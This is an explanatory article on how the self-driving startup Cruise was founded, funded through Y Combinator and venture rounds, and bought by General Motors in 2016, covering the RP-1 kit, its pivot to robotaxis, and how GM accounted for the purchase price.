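# Cruise and General Motors: how a Y Combinator self-driving startup was funded, bought and absorbed by a carmaker

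## Self-driving cars, startup funding and carmakers around 2016

Cruise was a self-driving car company founded in San Francisco in 2013. In early 2014 it went through Y Combinator, a programme that gives very young companies a little money, advice and introductions to investors. On 11 March 2016 General Motors (GM), the largest American carmaker, announced that it would buy Cruise, which had yet to sell a product. Cruise had about 40 staff at the time, according to *GM Buying Self-Driving Tech Startup for More Than $1 Billion* (Primack and Korosec, 2016). Under GM it grew to nearly 4,000 employees, took money from outside investors and ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In October 2023 one of those taxis dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and California's regulators suspended Cruise's driverless permits. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. On 4 February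 2025 it announced that it had taken full ownership of Cruise and would put the company's technology into Super Cruise, a driver assistance product that GM had developed separately, despite the name (GM, 2025). Half of Cruise's remaining staff lost their jobs, nearly 1,000 people according to a source in Claims Journal's *GM Takes Full Control of Cruise in Autonomous Personal Vehicle Shift* (2025).

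KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported from GM's filings that GM paid $581 million for a controlling stake in Cruise in 2016, and that Cruise then had more than $10 billion of operating losses against less than $500 million of revenue. A driverless taxi business loses money for years under any owner, so these totals alone don't show whether Cruise would have done better as an independent company. That depends on what it takes to build such a business and how young companies usually fund it.

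### Driver assistance and driverless operation

Engineers sort automated driving on a scale from 0 to 5, which the standards body SAE International publishes as J3016. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, publishes a plain version called *Levels of Automation*. Most of the examples below come from *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022).

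| Level | Who drives | Who watches the road | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Automatic emergency braking, blind spot warning |
| 1 | Human, with help on steering or on speed | Human | Lane centring, or adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Human, with help on both at once | Human | Super Cruise |
| 3 | System, until it asks the human to take over | System | Traffic jam chauffeur |
| 4 | System, within a limited area or set conditions | System | Local driverless taxi |
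| 5 | System, everywhere and in all conditions | System | None in service |

The most important boundary for Cruise is between levels 2 and 3 of driving automation. SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a chart already in circulation when GM bought the company, assigns monitoring of the road to the human up to level 2 and to the system from level 3 upwards. At level 2 a person counts as the driver even with hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals. The software can therefore be useful long before it is complete, because the driver can catch what it misses. A driverless car has to handle a burst water main or a police officer waving traffic through a red light without that help, or at least recognise that it can't and stop somewhere safe.

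At level 3 the human may look away but must take over on request. At level 4 nobody has to take over as long as the car stays within its limits, and the car may not have a steering wheel. The chief purpose of the 2021 revision was to clarify the boundary between these two levels, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), which also mentions new terms for remote support. The scale sorts systems by who is responsible, not by how hard they are to build, so a level 4 shuttle on one quiet loop may need far less engineering than a good level 2 system for most of the highways in North America.

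GM ended up choosing an automated driving business that involves no taxis. Its Super Cruise system worked on 750,000 miles of North American roads by February 2025. The next step is eyes-off driving, roughly level 3, which lets the owner of a private car stop watching the road under set conditions. *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’* (St. John and Householder, 2026) reported that GM has promised it for 2028 on the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an electric SUV. *GM expands ‘eyes-off’ autonomous driving plans to pickups and SUVs* (Compton, 2026) covered a wider rollout that GM set out that October. The analyst Sam Abuelsamid told St. John and Householder that buyers will pay more readily for eyes-off driving because it gives them back some of their time.

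### What a robotaxi service consists of

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers for hire with no human driver. It is usually an ordinary car fitted with cameras, radar and, at most developers, lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Google's early test cars used a $75,000 lidar unit, which cost more than the Toyota Prius it was mounted on. By 2017 the Google project had become Waymo and was making its own lidar at about a tenth of the cost. Most developers also survey a city first and store a detailed map of its lanes, kerbs and signals, so the car has less to compute while driving. Many times a second, the software identifies the objects around the car, predicts where each will move, and picks a path and a speed.

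A self-driving developer without a factory has to buy its vehicles from a company that has one. Google's project ordered 100 Chrysler Pacifica minivans in May 2016, and two years later, as Waymo, it ordered up to 20,000 Jaguar SUVs at an estimated cost of more than $1 billion.

Driverless cars still rely on remote assistance, in which staff in a control room advise a car that is stuck or unsure. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the fullest company account. The car sends a specific question, an agent answers, and the driving system decides whether to use the answer. Agents do not steer or watch any car continuously. Waymo says that in February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. This ratio makes the economics possible, because a service that needed one person per car would save nothing on drivers' wages. That same month,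 Senator Markey's office sent 14 questions about remote assistance to each of seven American operators. It argues that a car with nobody behind the wheel needs much stricter remote assistance safeguards than one with a human backup.

Robotaxi fleets also need real estate. Cars earn no fares while they charge or wait for a cleaner, and a depot at the edge of town means long empty drives between rides. In Axios' *What's next in robotaxis* (2026), the head of a company that manages Waymo cars says a mid-sized market needs four to six service sites. A depot builder in the same article says each site draws 4 to 12 megawatts, "and that's hard to find in an urban core." Uber plans to spend $100 million on depots in three cities.

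In California, where Cruise ran its main service, two agencies issue the permits for self-driving services. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the vehicle may be on the road, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers in it. The commission's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* describes two kinds of programme. Pilot programmes, which allow rides but no fares, were authorised in May 2018, about two years after GM bought Cruise. Deployment programmes, which allow fares, followed in November 2020. Both kinds have a version with a safety driver and a version without, and each version requires the matching DMV permit, so a company that loses its standing with one agency can't carry on with only the other's approval.

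The requirements have grown since. Under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to run a commercial service. It must cover 50,000 miles in each phase with light vehicles and submit a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, area, speed or weather conditions without shutting it down.

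### The field in 2013 to 2016

Much of the early work on self-driving cars came out of contests that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in 2004, 2005 and 2007. Sebastian Thrun, who had built Stanford's entries with a group of engineers, helped start Google's self-driving project in January 2009, and the project used Stanford's software. In May 2014 Google showed a prototype with no steering wheel or pedals. In the autumn of 2015 a blind man rode through Austin, Texas, in a Google car with no test driver. By the end of that year the project's cars had driven more than a million miles, and Google had spent $1.1 billion on the project.

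Tesla started with driver assistance. Its Autopilot, which reached customers' cars in October 2015, steered and held a speed on the highway while the owner kept watch. Uber, the ride-hailing company, had a clear motive to develop self-driving cars because it shared every fare with a driver. Google had invested $250 million in Uber in 2013, according to the Associated Press' *General Motors invests $500m in Lyft, forms partnership* (2016), and the two then became competitors. In August 2016 Uber bought Otto, a self-driving truck startup, for $680 million.

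Ride-hailing worried carmakers even with human drivers, because people who can summon a car by phone have less reason to own one. Removing the driver would make rides even cheaper. IEEE Spectrum's *GM and Lyft Team Up for Robot Taxi Service* raised the prospect that successful robot taxis would reduce the number of cars on the road and free parking land for other uses, which could benefit cities but hurt car sales.

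Investors already expected ride-hailing to grow faster than carmaking. In January 2016 a private funding round valued Lyft, Uber's smaller American rival, at $5.5 billion, on expected revenue of around $1 billion. GM was worth $53 billion on the stock market, on 2014 revenue of $153 billion, according to the Associated Press. Lyft was therefore valued at more than five dollars per dollar of revenue, and GM at about 35 cents. Comparing a private valuation with a stock market one is rough, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain.

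### General Motors in early 2016

GM responded by buying into ride-hailing. On 4 January 2016, GM (2016) announced that it would invest $500 million in Lyft and take a seat on Lyft's board. The two companies would develop a network of on-demand autonomous cars, and in the meantime GM would rent cars to Lyft's human drivers through hubs in several cities. The Christian Science Monitor's *GM invests $500 million in Lyft. Are we closer to self-driving cars?* (2016) reports that serious talks had begun only about three months earlier, and that both companies expected car ownership to change a great deal. According to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *GM Invests $500m in Lyft for Autonomous Car Alliance* (2016), they also agreed that autonomous cars would probably reach the public first through ride-hailing rather than private sale. GM based its work with Cruise on this expectation for the next eight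 years.

In a smaller move, GM combined several car-sharing trials into one business called Maven, aimed at people who wanted to use a car without owning it.

GM also had its own internal self-driving team, under the executive Doug Parks, and Super Cruise was due in 2017 on a single model, the Cadillac CT6. According to SiliconANGLE's *GM invests $500M in Lyft, banks on autonomous on-demand rides* (2016), GM intended to have a fleet of autonomous Chevrolet Volts ready for staff to test by the end of 2016. GM and Lyft gave no timeline for their network. GM claimed "deep knowledge of autonomous technology" in the Lyft announcement, but nine weeks later it was buying a 40-person startup for its software. The purchase may reflect doubt about the in-house work, or simply impatience. Primack and Korosec noted that critics had been calling GM slow for some time.

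### How a startup gets its money

A startup like Cruise spends money for years before it earns any, and it raises that money in stages. The first investor is often an accelerator, which gives very young companies a little money, advice and access to other investors in return for a share of the company. Y Combinator, which began in 2005, is the best known. It takes companies in batches and works with them for about three months, ending with a Demo Day where the founders present to investors. Most of the companies never become worth much, and the accelerator makes its return on the few that become very large.

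Startups often raise their next money as convertible debt, a loan that turns into shares at a later funding round. This is faster than selling shares because nobody has to agree yet on what a company with no product is worth. Suppose the founders hold 8 million shares and borrow $1 million on a note with a "cap" of $8 million. The cap means the loan will convert as if the company were worth no more than $8 million, or $1 a share. A year later a venture capital firm invests $4 million at $2 a share. This is a priced round because the investor and founders have now agreed on a value for the company. Leaving interest aside, the result looks like this.

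| Holder | Paid in | Shares | Stake | Share of a $220 million sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | – | 8 million | 73% | $160 million |
| Lender | $1 million | 1 million | 9% | $20 million |
| Venture firm | $4 million | 2 million | 18% | $40 million |

Eleven million shares at $2 each give the company a post-money valuation of $22 million, which is its value just after the investment, including the new cash. Further rounds follow the same pattern, each diluting the earlier shareholders, until the company lists on the stock market, is bought or runs out of money. Venture investors usually also have the right to get their money back first, which matters mainly when the company sells for a low price.

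The sequence suits software companies, which can show customers and revenue within a year or two, but it suits robotaxis badly. By March 2016, Cruise had raised a little over $18 million, most recently at a post-money valuation of about $90 million. Google had by then spent about 60 times that amount and still had no commercial service.

### Two routes and a third kind of owner

A self-driving startup as far along as Cruise was has two options. It can stay a separate company and keep raising its own money. The founders decide what to build and which carmakers to work with, but they must persuade investors again every year or two, and a bad market or a serious car crash at the wrong moment can put the company out of business. They also have to get their cars from another company.

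The work can also go on inside a company that already makes cars, whether it starts its own programme or buys one. A carmaker has a large budget and what economists call complementary assets, the things an inventor needs besides the invention to profit from it, such as factories, distribution and service. But the board that funds the robotaxis also funds the next pickup truck, and it can change its mind. When GM (2024) withdrew from robotaxis, it cited the time and money needed to scale the business, a more competitive market and its own "capital allocation priorities", and it expected to save more than $1 billion a year. A very successful robotaxi service might also shrink the market for the private cars that carmakers sell.

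Large technology companies are a third kind of owner, and Google is the main example. Google can spend profits from its other businesses, as a carmaker can, but like a startup it has no factory or car sales to protect. A comparison without this third category would wrongly count Waymo, which provided around 500,000 paid rides a week by mid-2026, as a success for independence or for corporate ownership in general.

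The categories overlap a little, since Waymo has taken money from outside investors, and so did Cruise while GM controlled it. In practice, they differ in who can decide to stop the spending: investors at the next round, a carmaker's board, or a technology company's board. In early 2016 Cruise was still planning another venture round, and GM entered talks as a possible investor. According to Primack and Korosec, the talks turned into a purchase, and the two sides worked out the agreement in under six weeks.

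## How Cruise was founded, funded and redirected, 2013 to early 2016

Kyle Vogt wanted to automate a car long before he started Cruise. As a teenager with a new learner's permit, he got bored while driving ten hours across western Kansas and decided that a computer could find the yellow lane markers and steer by them. He soon began building small autonomous vehicles. At MIT he joined a team of undergraduates, most of them in their first two years, who equipped a donated truck for DARPA's Grand Challenge. Their only steering motor failed on the day of a preliminary round, as Vogt recalled in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Kyle Vogt*.

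Vogt left MIT in his junior year for California and a startup called Justin.tv, which went online in 2007 as a live broadcast of one man's daily life. Justin Kan wore the camera, Emmett Shear wrote the website, Michael Seibel handled the business and Vogt built the video equipment. Too few people wanted to watch, but two companies grew out of the startup. Seibel spun out Socialcam, a video app that the software company Autodesk bought for $60 million in 2012. Shear turned the rest into Twitch, where people watch others play video games, and Amazon bought it for $970 million in 2014. *Driven in the Valley* (Griffith, 2016) gives the fullest account of this group and of Cruise's first two years.

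Twitch had taken about eight years to succeed, so Vogt looked for a project he could stand to work on for ten. He wanted a product that would depend on hard technology for its success and help many people directly. He tried writing a Gmail clone first. Then he remembered how much he had enjoyed the DARPA contest and checked how far self-driving technology had come since.

Accounts of the founding date differ by a few weeks. Vogt and an early partner, Jeremy Guillory, had applied to Y Combinator by 21 October 2013, according to StrictlyVC's *A Strange New Battle Begins Over Who Owns Cruise Automation*. A fact sheet Cruise gave the press the next year put the founding in November 2013 and named only Vogt. The two men had parted before the Y Combinator interview, and their dispute over ownership came back when GM bought the company.

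### Friends, Y Combinator and demo day

Vogt asked several friends to join him as co-founders, but none could commit immediately, and he decided that waiting would set him back too much. In the second month he went to investors with "nothing but a pile of parts and a 5 minute pitch", as he told Hontz (2014) in *The Story of Cruise (YC W14)*. He raised the money he wanted in about two weeks and had a core team two weeks later.

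Vogt had already been through Y Combinator and hadn't planned to go again. Justin Kan and Tikhon Bernstam, a friend who had founded the software company Parse, talked him into it. They argued that the programme would motivate his team, connect it with the other startups in the batch, and let it present to most of the leading investors at Demo Day. Vogt came to think that Demo Day alone made the programme worthwhile. Cruise joined the Winter 2014 batch, and the whole team worked towards Demo Day.

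Two weeks before Demo Day, the Cruise team broke the steering rack of their only prototype, and a replacement rack would have taken three weeks to arrive from Germany. They leased an identical car, had it in the garage within about two hours and spent the next 36 hours moving their equipment into it. After the first day of the event, the plastic parts Vogt had 3D-printed for the car melted in the sun. He and two engineers, Ian Rust and Rita Ciaravino, bought three more printers and rebuilt the system overnight. In the morning Vogt drove Justin Kan to the second day and let the car take over for a few miles of Highway 101.

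Kan had already invested $25,000 "because it's Kyle", he told Griffith, and he invested more after the ride. His younger brother Daniel joined Cruise just after Demo Day to run operations and became its second recognised founder. Daniel had interned for a summer at Justin.tv and had taken his own startup, Exec, through Y Combinator in 2012.

Two more friends invested through AngelList, a website where a lead investor forms a group, called a syndicate, to fund a single startup. Zach Coelius, an old friend of Vogt's, asked over coffee to invest when Cruise barely existed. Bernstam, who had once lived in the same building as Vogt, invested his own money first and later brought in a syndicate. Each syndicate put in $100,000, as Primack (2016) reported in *Equity Crowdfunding Just Had Its First Billion Dollar Exit*.

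Together the two syndicates supplied about 1% of what Cruise raised before the sale. The friends' timing mattered more than their money, because they committed when there was little to judge except Vogt himself. They also brought him back to Y Combinator, where Seibel and Justin Kan were both leaders by 2016. A founder with the same parts but without those friends would probably have needed much longer than two weeks. But Vogt's record at that point was still that of a gifted engineer at a company with mixed results, since Amazon didn't buy Twitch until August 2014, five months after Demo Day.

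### The RP-1 highway kit

Google had far more money than Cruise and still had not finished a driverless car, so Vogt did not want to compete with it directly. He looked for the simplest product drivers would pay for and settled on highway driving with a human as backup. Cruise would fit the system to cars people already owned and spend the profits on research into fully driverless cars.

Cruise opened advance sales of its product, the RP-1, on 23 June 2014. It cost $10,000, including installation at Cruise's workshop in San Francisco, and fitted only the Audi A4 and S4 from 2012 onwards. Cruise planned to make a first run of 50 and to start installing them in early 2015. Buyers could reserve one for $1,000 instead of paying in full, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Forget Google*. The company had about eight employees at the time.

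Autoblog (2014) printed Cruise's fact sheet, which describes the three main parts of the RP-1. A pod on the roof held the sensors, chiefly cameras and radar. A computer in the trunk located the lane and the car ahead. Actuators, small motors hidden in the driver's footwell, moved the steering and the pedals. The driver entered an approved highway, settled into a lane and pressed a button. The RP-1 then kept the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car in front, slowed or stopped for traffic, and set off again when the road cleared.

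Cruise's kit had no connection to the Audi A4's own electronics. Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars who had followed Cruise from the start, explained why in *Small startup "Cruise" plans to sell modification kits for highway driving*. A computer couldn't operate the A4's brakes electronically, so Cruise put a physical actuator on the brake, and it put another on the steering wheel instead of using the car's own steering motor. This was clumsier than working through the car's electronics, but in principle it let Cruise adapt the kit to almost any car, even without the manufacturer's help.

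Vogt claimed that the RP-1 could drive hands-free at up to 80 miles per hour. In IEEE Spectrum's *Will Cruise Automation Let You Upgrade Your Dumb Car to Supersmart Status?*, he compared it with the best system on sale, the Mercedes S-Class's, which required hands on the wheel and couldn't hold the lane in sharper curves because it steered by braking one front wheel. The RP-1 was then at least six months from its first planned installation.

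The RP-1 required the driver to keep watching the road and be ready to take over, which makes it a level 2 system on the SAE scale. Drivers could turn it on only along stretches of California highway where Cruise had collected enough data. Adding roads took hundreds of hours of driving and analysis. The kit had no lidar, because Vogt thought it was still too hard to make a unit with long range, low cost and low power consumption.

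The public demonstration took place on a disused Navy runway in Alameda, across the bay from San Francisco. Y Combinator's *For $10,000, your car can drive itself* (2014) mentions that the software wasn't finished. Templeton, who rode in the car the week before the announcement, found that it drove well but drifted slightly where the lane widened. Insurance rules kept it under 40 miles per hour, half the speed Vogt claimed for it. Small orange cones marked the lane, and Templeton noted that a computer can see cones much more easily than painted lines. The demonstration therefore showed that the actuators and basic control worked, but it gave very little evidence of how the RP-1 would behave in highway traffic.

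### From kits to driverless fleets

Cruise never put the RP-1 on the market. Vogt and others have attributed this mainly to the kit itself and to another business that looked more attractive.

The kit had to be adapted to each car model. Vogt had assumed that three models would cover about 80% of the San Francisco market. When Cruise surveyed its users, it found their cars "all over the place", and Vogt concluded that selling a decent number of kits would mean supporting 20 to 50 models, each with its own hardware and regular maintenance. Griffith puts the number of makes and models in the hundreds, which is closer to what the whole country would have required. Vogt had already told IEEE Spectrum that adapting the system to many cars would be "no easy task", so he knew about the problem but underestimated it.

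Vogt has since given safety and liability as further reasons against kits. A manufacturer can change a car's software without telling the company that modified the car, the anti-lock brakes can activate unexpectedly, and it is hard to tell who is at fault after a failure. Vogt said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he hadn't understood all of this at the time. He learned some of it at GM, so these reasons better explain why he wouldn't return to kits than why he gave them up.

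Ride-hailing was a larger business than retrofits. Uber and Lyft were growing very fast, but Vogt believed they were losing money on nearly every ride and that the driver was the obvious cost to remove. A self-driving car was too expensive for most private buyers, but a fleet operator could spread the cost over many paid trips a day. In *A Driverless Car and a World-Changing Idea*, published by the Cruise investor Spark Capital, Vogt says the retrofits stopped making sense once he realized he wanted to build something completely different.

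Kit sales to Audi owners also could not plausibly have paid for driverless research. The planned fifty kits at $10,000 each would have brought in $500,000 before hardware costs, a tiny fraction of what Google was spending. Cruise had meanwhile found that investors would fund the research, and Vogt gives their interest as one reason he felt able to drop the kit altogether.

The change made Cruise more dependent on other companies. Kit customers supplied their own cars, and their payments brought in some cash. For a driverless fleet, Cruise would have to get cars from a manufacturer and cash from investors. It now needed carmakers, although IEEE Spectrum had described the RP-1 as a threat to them because a firm selling add-on kits might take the profit from self-driving technology and leave them only the business of making cars.

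Sources disagree about when Cruise abandoned the RP-1. *Cruise (autonomous vehicle)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article on iiab.live, gives January 2014. That can't be right, because Cruise was still preparing the kit for Demo Day in March and began selling it in June. The date may be a slip for January 2015. Griffith dates the change to 2015, while Vogt says it came after about a year of work on the highway system, which points to late 2014. These two dates are compatible if Vogt decided over the winter and the company moved its engineers across in the following months. Cruise had certainly changed direction by June 2015, when it got its California permit to test self-driving cars on public roads.

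Outsiders had good reason to be confused, because Cruise kept advertising the kit. In January 2016 its website still offered the RP-1, and the company said it had pre-sold a first run of 250, five times the number it announced in 2014. Vogt declined to say whether any had shipped, according to TechCentral.ie's *San Francisco has had its first autonomous car accident* (2016). He later confirmed that Cruise never launched the product. In the week of the sale, Electrek still described Cruise as focused on aftermarket systems.

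### The money before the sale

Y Combinator changed its standard terms in April 2014, just after Cruise's batch, and began paying $120,000 for 7% of each company. When it announced the change, it described the earlier deal as an average of $17,000 for 7%, plus $80,000 from outside venture firms through a "safe", or "simple agreement for future equity". A safe turns into shares at a later funding round, as convertible debt does, but it isn't a loan. Y Combinator had introduced it only in December 2013, in Graham's *Announcing the Safe, a Replacement for Convertible Notes*. Cruise's terms may have been slightly different, since the $17,000 was an average.

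| Date | Source of the money | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2014 | Y Combinator, standard terms | about $17,000 | 7% of the shares |
| Early 2014 | Venture firms, through Y Combinator | $80,000 | Safe, converting on the terms of the next round |
| After Demo Day, 2014 | Seed investors | $4.3 million | Convertible debt |
| Autumn 2015 | Spark Capital and others | $12.5 million | Series A shares |
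| Probably after the Series A | Not named | $2.0 million | Convertible |
| **Total by March 2016** | | **over $18 million** | **Last post-money valuation about $90 million** |

The $2.0 million convertible comes from startups.one.gob.es' *Cruise*, a database entry that lists it after the Series A without a date. A convertible at that stage usually funds a company until its next priced round. Adding the $2.0 million to the two larger amounts gives $18.8 million, which is consistent with both the "over $18 million" that Primack and Korosec reported and the $19 million in Kokalitcheva (2016), *Auto Startups Get a Closer Look After GM's Latest $1 Billion Acquisition*.

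Sources also name the rounds differently. Primack describes a Series A and a Series B, each with one AngelList syndicate. Spark Capital says it led the Series A in 2015. Coelius invested while Cruise was starting up, so Primack's "Series A" is probably the 2014 seed money and his "Series B" the round Spark led.

Y Combinator's $17,000 for 7% implies a valuation of about $243,000. Sramana Mitra's *YCombinator's Further Evolution Into A Seed Fund* (2014) arrives at $1.4 million by treating the full $97,000 as the price of the 7%, although $80,000 of that bought additional shares. Neither figure is a good guide to the market price, because founders accept a low valuation in return for Y Combinator's advice and introductions. Less than two years later, investors valued Cruise at about $90 million. If that valuation dates from the Series A, the round's $12.5 million bought roughly 14% of the company.

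Spark was an unusual backer for Cruise because it was known for backing consumer internet companies such as Twitter and Tumblr, and few established venture firms had yet invested in self-driving cars. Nabeel Hyatt, a Spark partner, met Vogt three or four times and came back a few days later with a financial model that Vogt called "ridiculously complex" and, in hindsight, accurate. A Spark partner then became the only outsider on Cruise's board, according to Gulf News. Vogt and his colleagues were therefore still largely free to decide what to do with the company.

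Cruise's Series A would last about 18 months with a staff of 40, assuming that salary, space and equipment cost roughly $200,000 a year per person, or $8 million a year in total. That estimate leaves out any serious spending on cars. Cruise could afford to develop a prototype with this money but not to build a fleet, so it was looking for more within months of the round.

### What Cruise had built by early 2016

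Cruise had moved its tests from Audis on the highway to small electric Nissan Leafs in San Francisco. City driving is much harder for the software, which has to handle traffic lights, junctions, cyclists and people stepping into the road. The engineers began with simple hand-written rules. To detect a traffic light, for example, a program can look for patches of the right colour in the camera image. Such rules fail easily, but they let a team get the whole system running before it replaces each part with a neural network, software that learns from examples.

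Vogt has said that Cruise reached level 4, where the car needs no human backup, in three months. That can describe what Cruise was designing in 2015, but its test records show that the cars still needed human backup. In June 2015 they covered less than 5 miles on California roads, with more than 500 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or more than one every two miles. A disengagement is when the safety driver takes over because the system has failed or seems about to. Over so short a distance, the rate reflects only a handful of events. By September 2016 the cars were covering more than 2,000 miles a month, with fewer than 3 disengagements per 1,000 miles, as Harris reported in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*.

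The improvement also spans the sale, so some of it came while GM was funding Cruise. Cruise was testing three Leafs in January 2016 and five in April, according to *Who Is Winning the Race to Build Self-Driving Cars?* (Korosec, 2017). Google's cars drove about 424,000 miles in the period covered by its first report to the California DMV, with 341 disengagements, or 0.8 per 1,000 miles. Each company decides what counts as a disengagement, so the rates are hard to compare, but this does not affect the gap in mileage.

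On the afternoon of 8 January 2016, one of the Leafs hit an empty, parked Toyota Prius in San Francisco. The car had drifted left in its lane under computer control and was correcting to the right when the safety driver, whom the test programme relied on as a backup, took over but didn't change its path. Nobody was hurt and both cars had minor damage. Cruise attributed the final mistake to the driver. Vogt said he had been alerted several seconds earlier and had enough time to react.

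California published its first disengagement reports that same month, but according to Consumer Watchdog, the DMV exempted Cruise because it hadn't held its permit long enough. Cruise had about 40 people, a few converted Leafs, and no sales figures or published test results, so a prospective partner had to ride in the cars to judge it. GM's people came so often that Cruise had to start testing beyond its one fixed route in San Francisco. Rust told Griffith that a second demonstration on the same streets would have made the visitors wonder whether the car ran on rails.

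## How General Motors bought Cruise and what it paid

### From an investment offer to a purchase

GM's interest in Cruise began with technology scouts at its venture capital arm. Vogt told Spark Capital that the scouts were "just kind of sniffing around" until they heard how quickly Cruise had moved from highway driving to driverless city cars. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, said in July 2016 that GM had been following Cruise for a couple of years. That would mean GM started following it around the time Cruise was selling the RP-1.

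Cruise held similar meetings with other large carmakers and parts suppliers, and used them as deadlines. Rust, who had come from Google's experimental research lab, thought startups without demanding customers could let development drag on for years. A visit from GM meant the car had to do something new by a particular day. Dan Ammann, GM's president, told Griffith that the team had "moved along another nine steps" each time GM came back. GM could judge from the rides how fast the engineers worked, but could learn little about how often the car would fail over thousands of miles.

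GM first offered to invest in Cruise. The offer got as far as a term sheet, a short document that sets out the main terms before lawyers write the contracts, but Vogt didn't want the deal. He expected it to give GM almost exclusive access to Cruise's technology, while other carmakers would assume that Cruise was tied to GM and stop talking to it. Vogt called this a "signaling risk", and it was serious because Cruise now depended on carmakers for its vehicles. A minority investment could have driven away other carmakers without giving Cruise full use of GM's factories.

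Ammann came back and asked about GM buying the whole company. A sale would tie Cruise to GM even more closely, but it would give Cruise GM's resources and let it build its system into GM's new electric car. The two sides reached agreement in under six weeks, so they can't have started discussing the terms of a purchase before the end of January 2016, when GM's investment in Lyft was less than a month old.

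GM announced the purchase on 11 March. Cruise would stay in San Francisco and operate as an independent unit within the autonomous vehicle team that GM had recently formed under Doug Parks. A GM spokesman told Primack and Korosec that GM planned to grow Cruise aggressively, and Cruise's website already listed ten job openings, mostly in engineering.

### Why GM bought and why Cruise sold

GM said it was buying Cruise for speed and talent. In its *GM to Acquire Cruise Automation to Accelerate Autonomous Vehicle Development* (2016), Mark Reuss, GM's head of product development, said Cruise gave the company a technology advantage "unmatched in our industry". That was plausible only if "industry" meant carmakers, because Google was far ahead of Cruise in test mileage.

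Barra was more specific four months later, when an analyst asked what GM had considered in buying a company that was still mostly a technology (Thomson Reuters, *Q2 2016 General Motors Co Earnings Call*, 2016). She answered that GM had watched Cruise's progress in machine learning and had done "a complete make/buy analysis", which compares the cost and time of developing something in-house with those of buying it. GM concluded that Cruise's software would fit with its own work and speed it up. Barra gave no figures from the analysis. She said that GM was already testing self-driving versions of its new electric car, the Chevrolet Bolt, on public roads around San Francisco with safety drivers, and that its work on autonomous cars was helping it recruit people from technology companies.

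GM first offered to invest in Cruise and moved to a full purchase after Vogt turned the investment down. The first offer suggests that GM would have been content with an arrangement short of full ownership, such as buying a stake and licensing the software.

Vogt's stated reason for selling was scale. On the day of the announcement he called the sale a "necessary step" towards bringing the technology to market quickly, and in September he told Griffith that Cruise could build and deploy cars in large numbers with GM. He later said this would be much faster than raising one funding round after another. The argument was strong in that GM could supply the cars and money Cruise was short of, but it depended on the two companies sharing a goal for as long as the work took.

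### The two prices

GM didn't disclose the price in March. A source told Primack and Korosec that it was "north of $1 billion" in cash and stock, and most of the press repeated that figure. When the deal closed on 12 May, GM said it would give details with its second-quarter results, according to GM Authority's *General Motors Completes Cruise Automation Acquisition* (2016). On 21 July GM's finance chief, Chuck Stevens, told analysts that GM had paid approximately $600 million at closing. When one of them mentioned the conflicting headlines and asked for the final price, Stevens said it was "$581 million at deal."

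General Motors' *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2016, divides the $581 million into $291 million in cash and about $290 million in newly issued GM shares. This bought all of Cruise's stock, although KQED later described the purchase as a controlling stake.

The $581 million figure was so far below $1 billion that Fortune checked its story the same day. Its sources from March stood by the higher figure, one of them after looking through the deal documents, according to *More on What GM Paid To Buy Cruise Automation* (Primack, 2016). Primack concluded that GM was describing the price very narrowly. He said the $581 million left out expected earn-outs, which depend on meeting targets after the sale, as well as retention packages, pay for employees whose shares had not yet vested, and cash in escrow.

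| Part of the deal | Amount | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $291 million | Paid at closing |
| New GM shares | about $290 million | Issued at closing |
| Retention, milestone and other later payments | about $420 million, if the total was $1 billion | Mostly that key people stayed or Cruise met its targets |

A GM spokesman told Primack that the company treated everything above $581 million as employment cost. Under American accounting rules, a payment that a seller would lose by leaving the job counts as wages for future work, even if the buyer promised it as part of the deal. Suppose GM promised an engineer $3 million in shares for staying three years. GM would record an expense of $1 million each year and include nothing in the purchase price. If the engineer resigned after one year, GM would not owe the rest. The annual report accordingly describes the retention and milestone agreements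 as "future costs".

Escrow fits this explanation less well because it normally counts as part of the price. It is money that a third party holds temporarily, usually to cover possible claims against the seller. If GM did treat everything above $581 million as employment cost, then either the $581 million included the escrow or the escrow's release depended on employees staying.

Cruise's shareholders sold the company for $581 million. GM was prepared to spend about $1 billion in total, including later payments to Cruise's people if they stayed and met their targets. GM gave no amounts for those payments, so the $1 billion figure relies on Fortune's sources. It also reflects what GM promised in 2016 rather than what it eventually paid.

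### What GM's accountants recorded

A company that buys another has to divide the purchase price among what it acquired. GM did this for Cruise in one sentence of its annual report, which breaks down as follows.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Intangible assets, mostly unfinished research and development | $130 million |
| Deferred tax liabilities, net of other assets | –$39 million |
| Goodwill | $490 million |
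| **Price at closing** | **$581 million** |

The $130 million is mainly the value of the self-driving software in May 2016. GM treated the software as having an indefinite life until Cruise finished and commercialised it, so GM did not write it down gradually as it would a completed product. The tax liability arises because GM now valued the software at $130 million in its accounts, while its value for tax purposes was still the much lower cost at which Cruise had carried it. GM would get no tax deduction for the difference. The $39 million is this liability minus Cruise's other assets.

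Goodwill, the part of the price left after subtracting the value of Cruise's identifiable net assets, was 84% of the total. Accounting rules make such a high share almost inevitable for a company like Cruise, so it does not prove that GM overpaid. GM could not list the engineers as an asset because it did not own them, so the value of a working team went into goodwill. GM attributed most of the goodwill to what it expected to gain by combining Cruise's software with its cars.

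The split shows how much GM depended on the engineers staying. If they had left in the summer of 2016, GM would have kept some unfinished software but lost most of the people who understood it.

### Terms borrowed from Twitch

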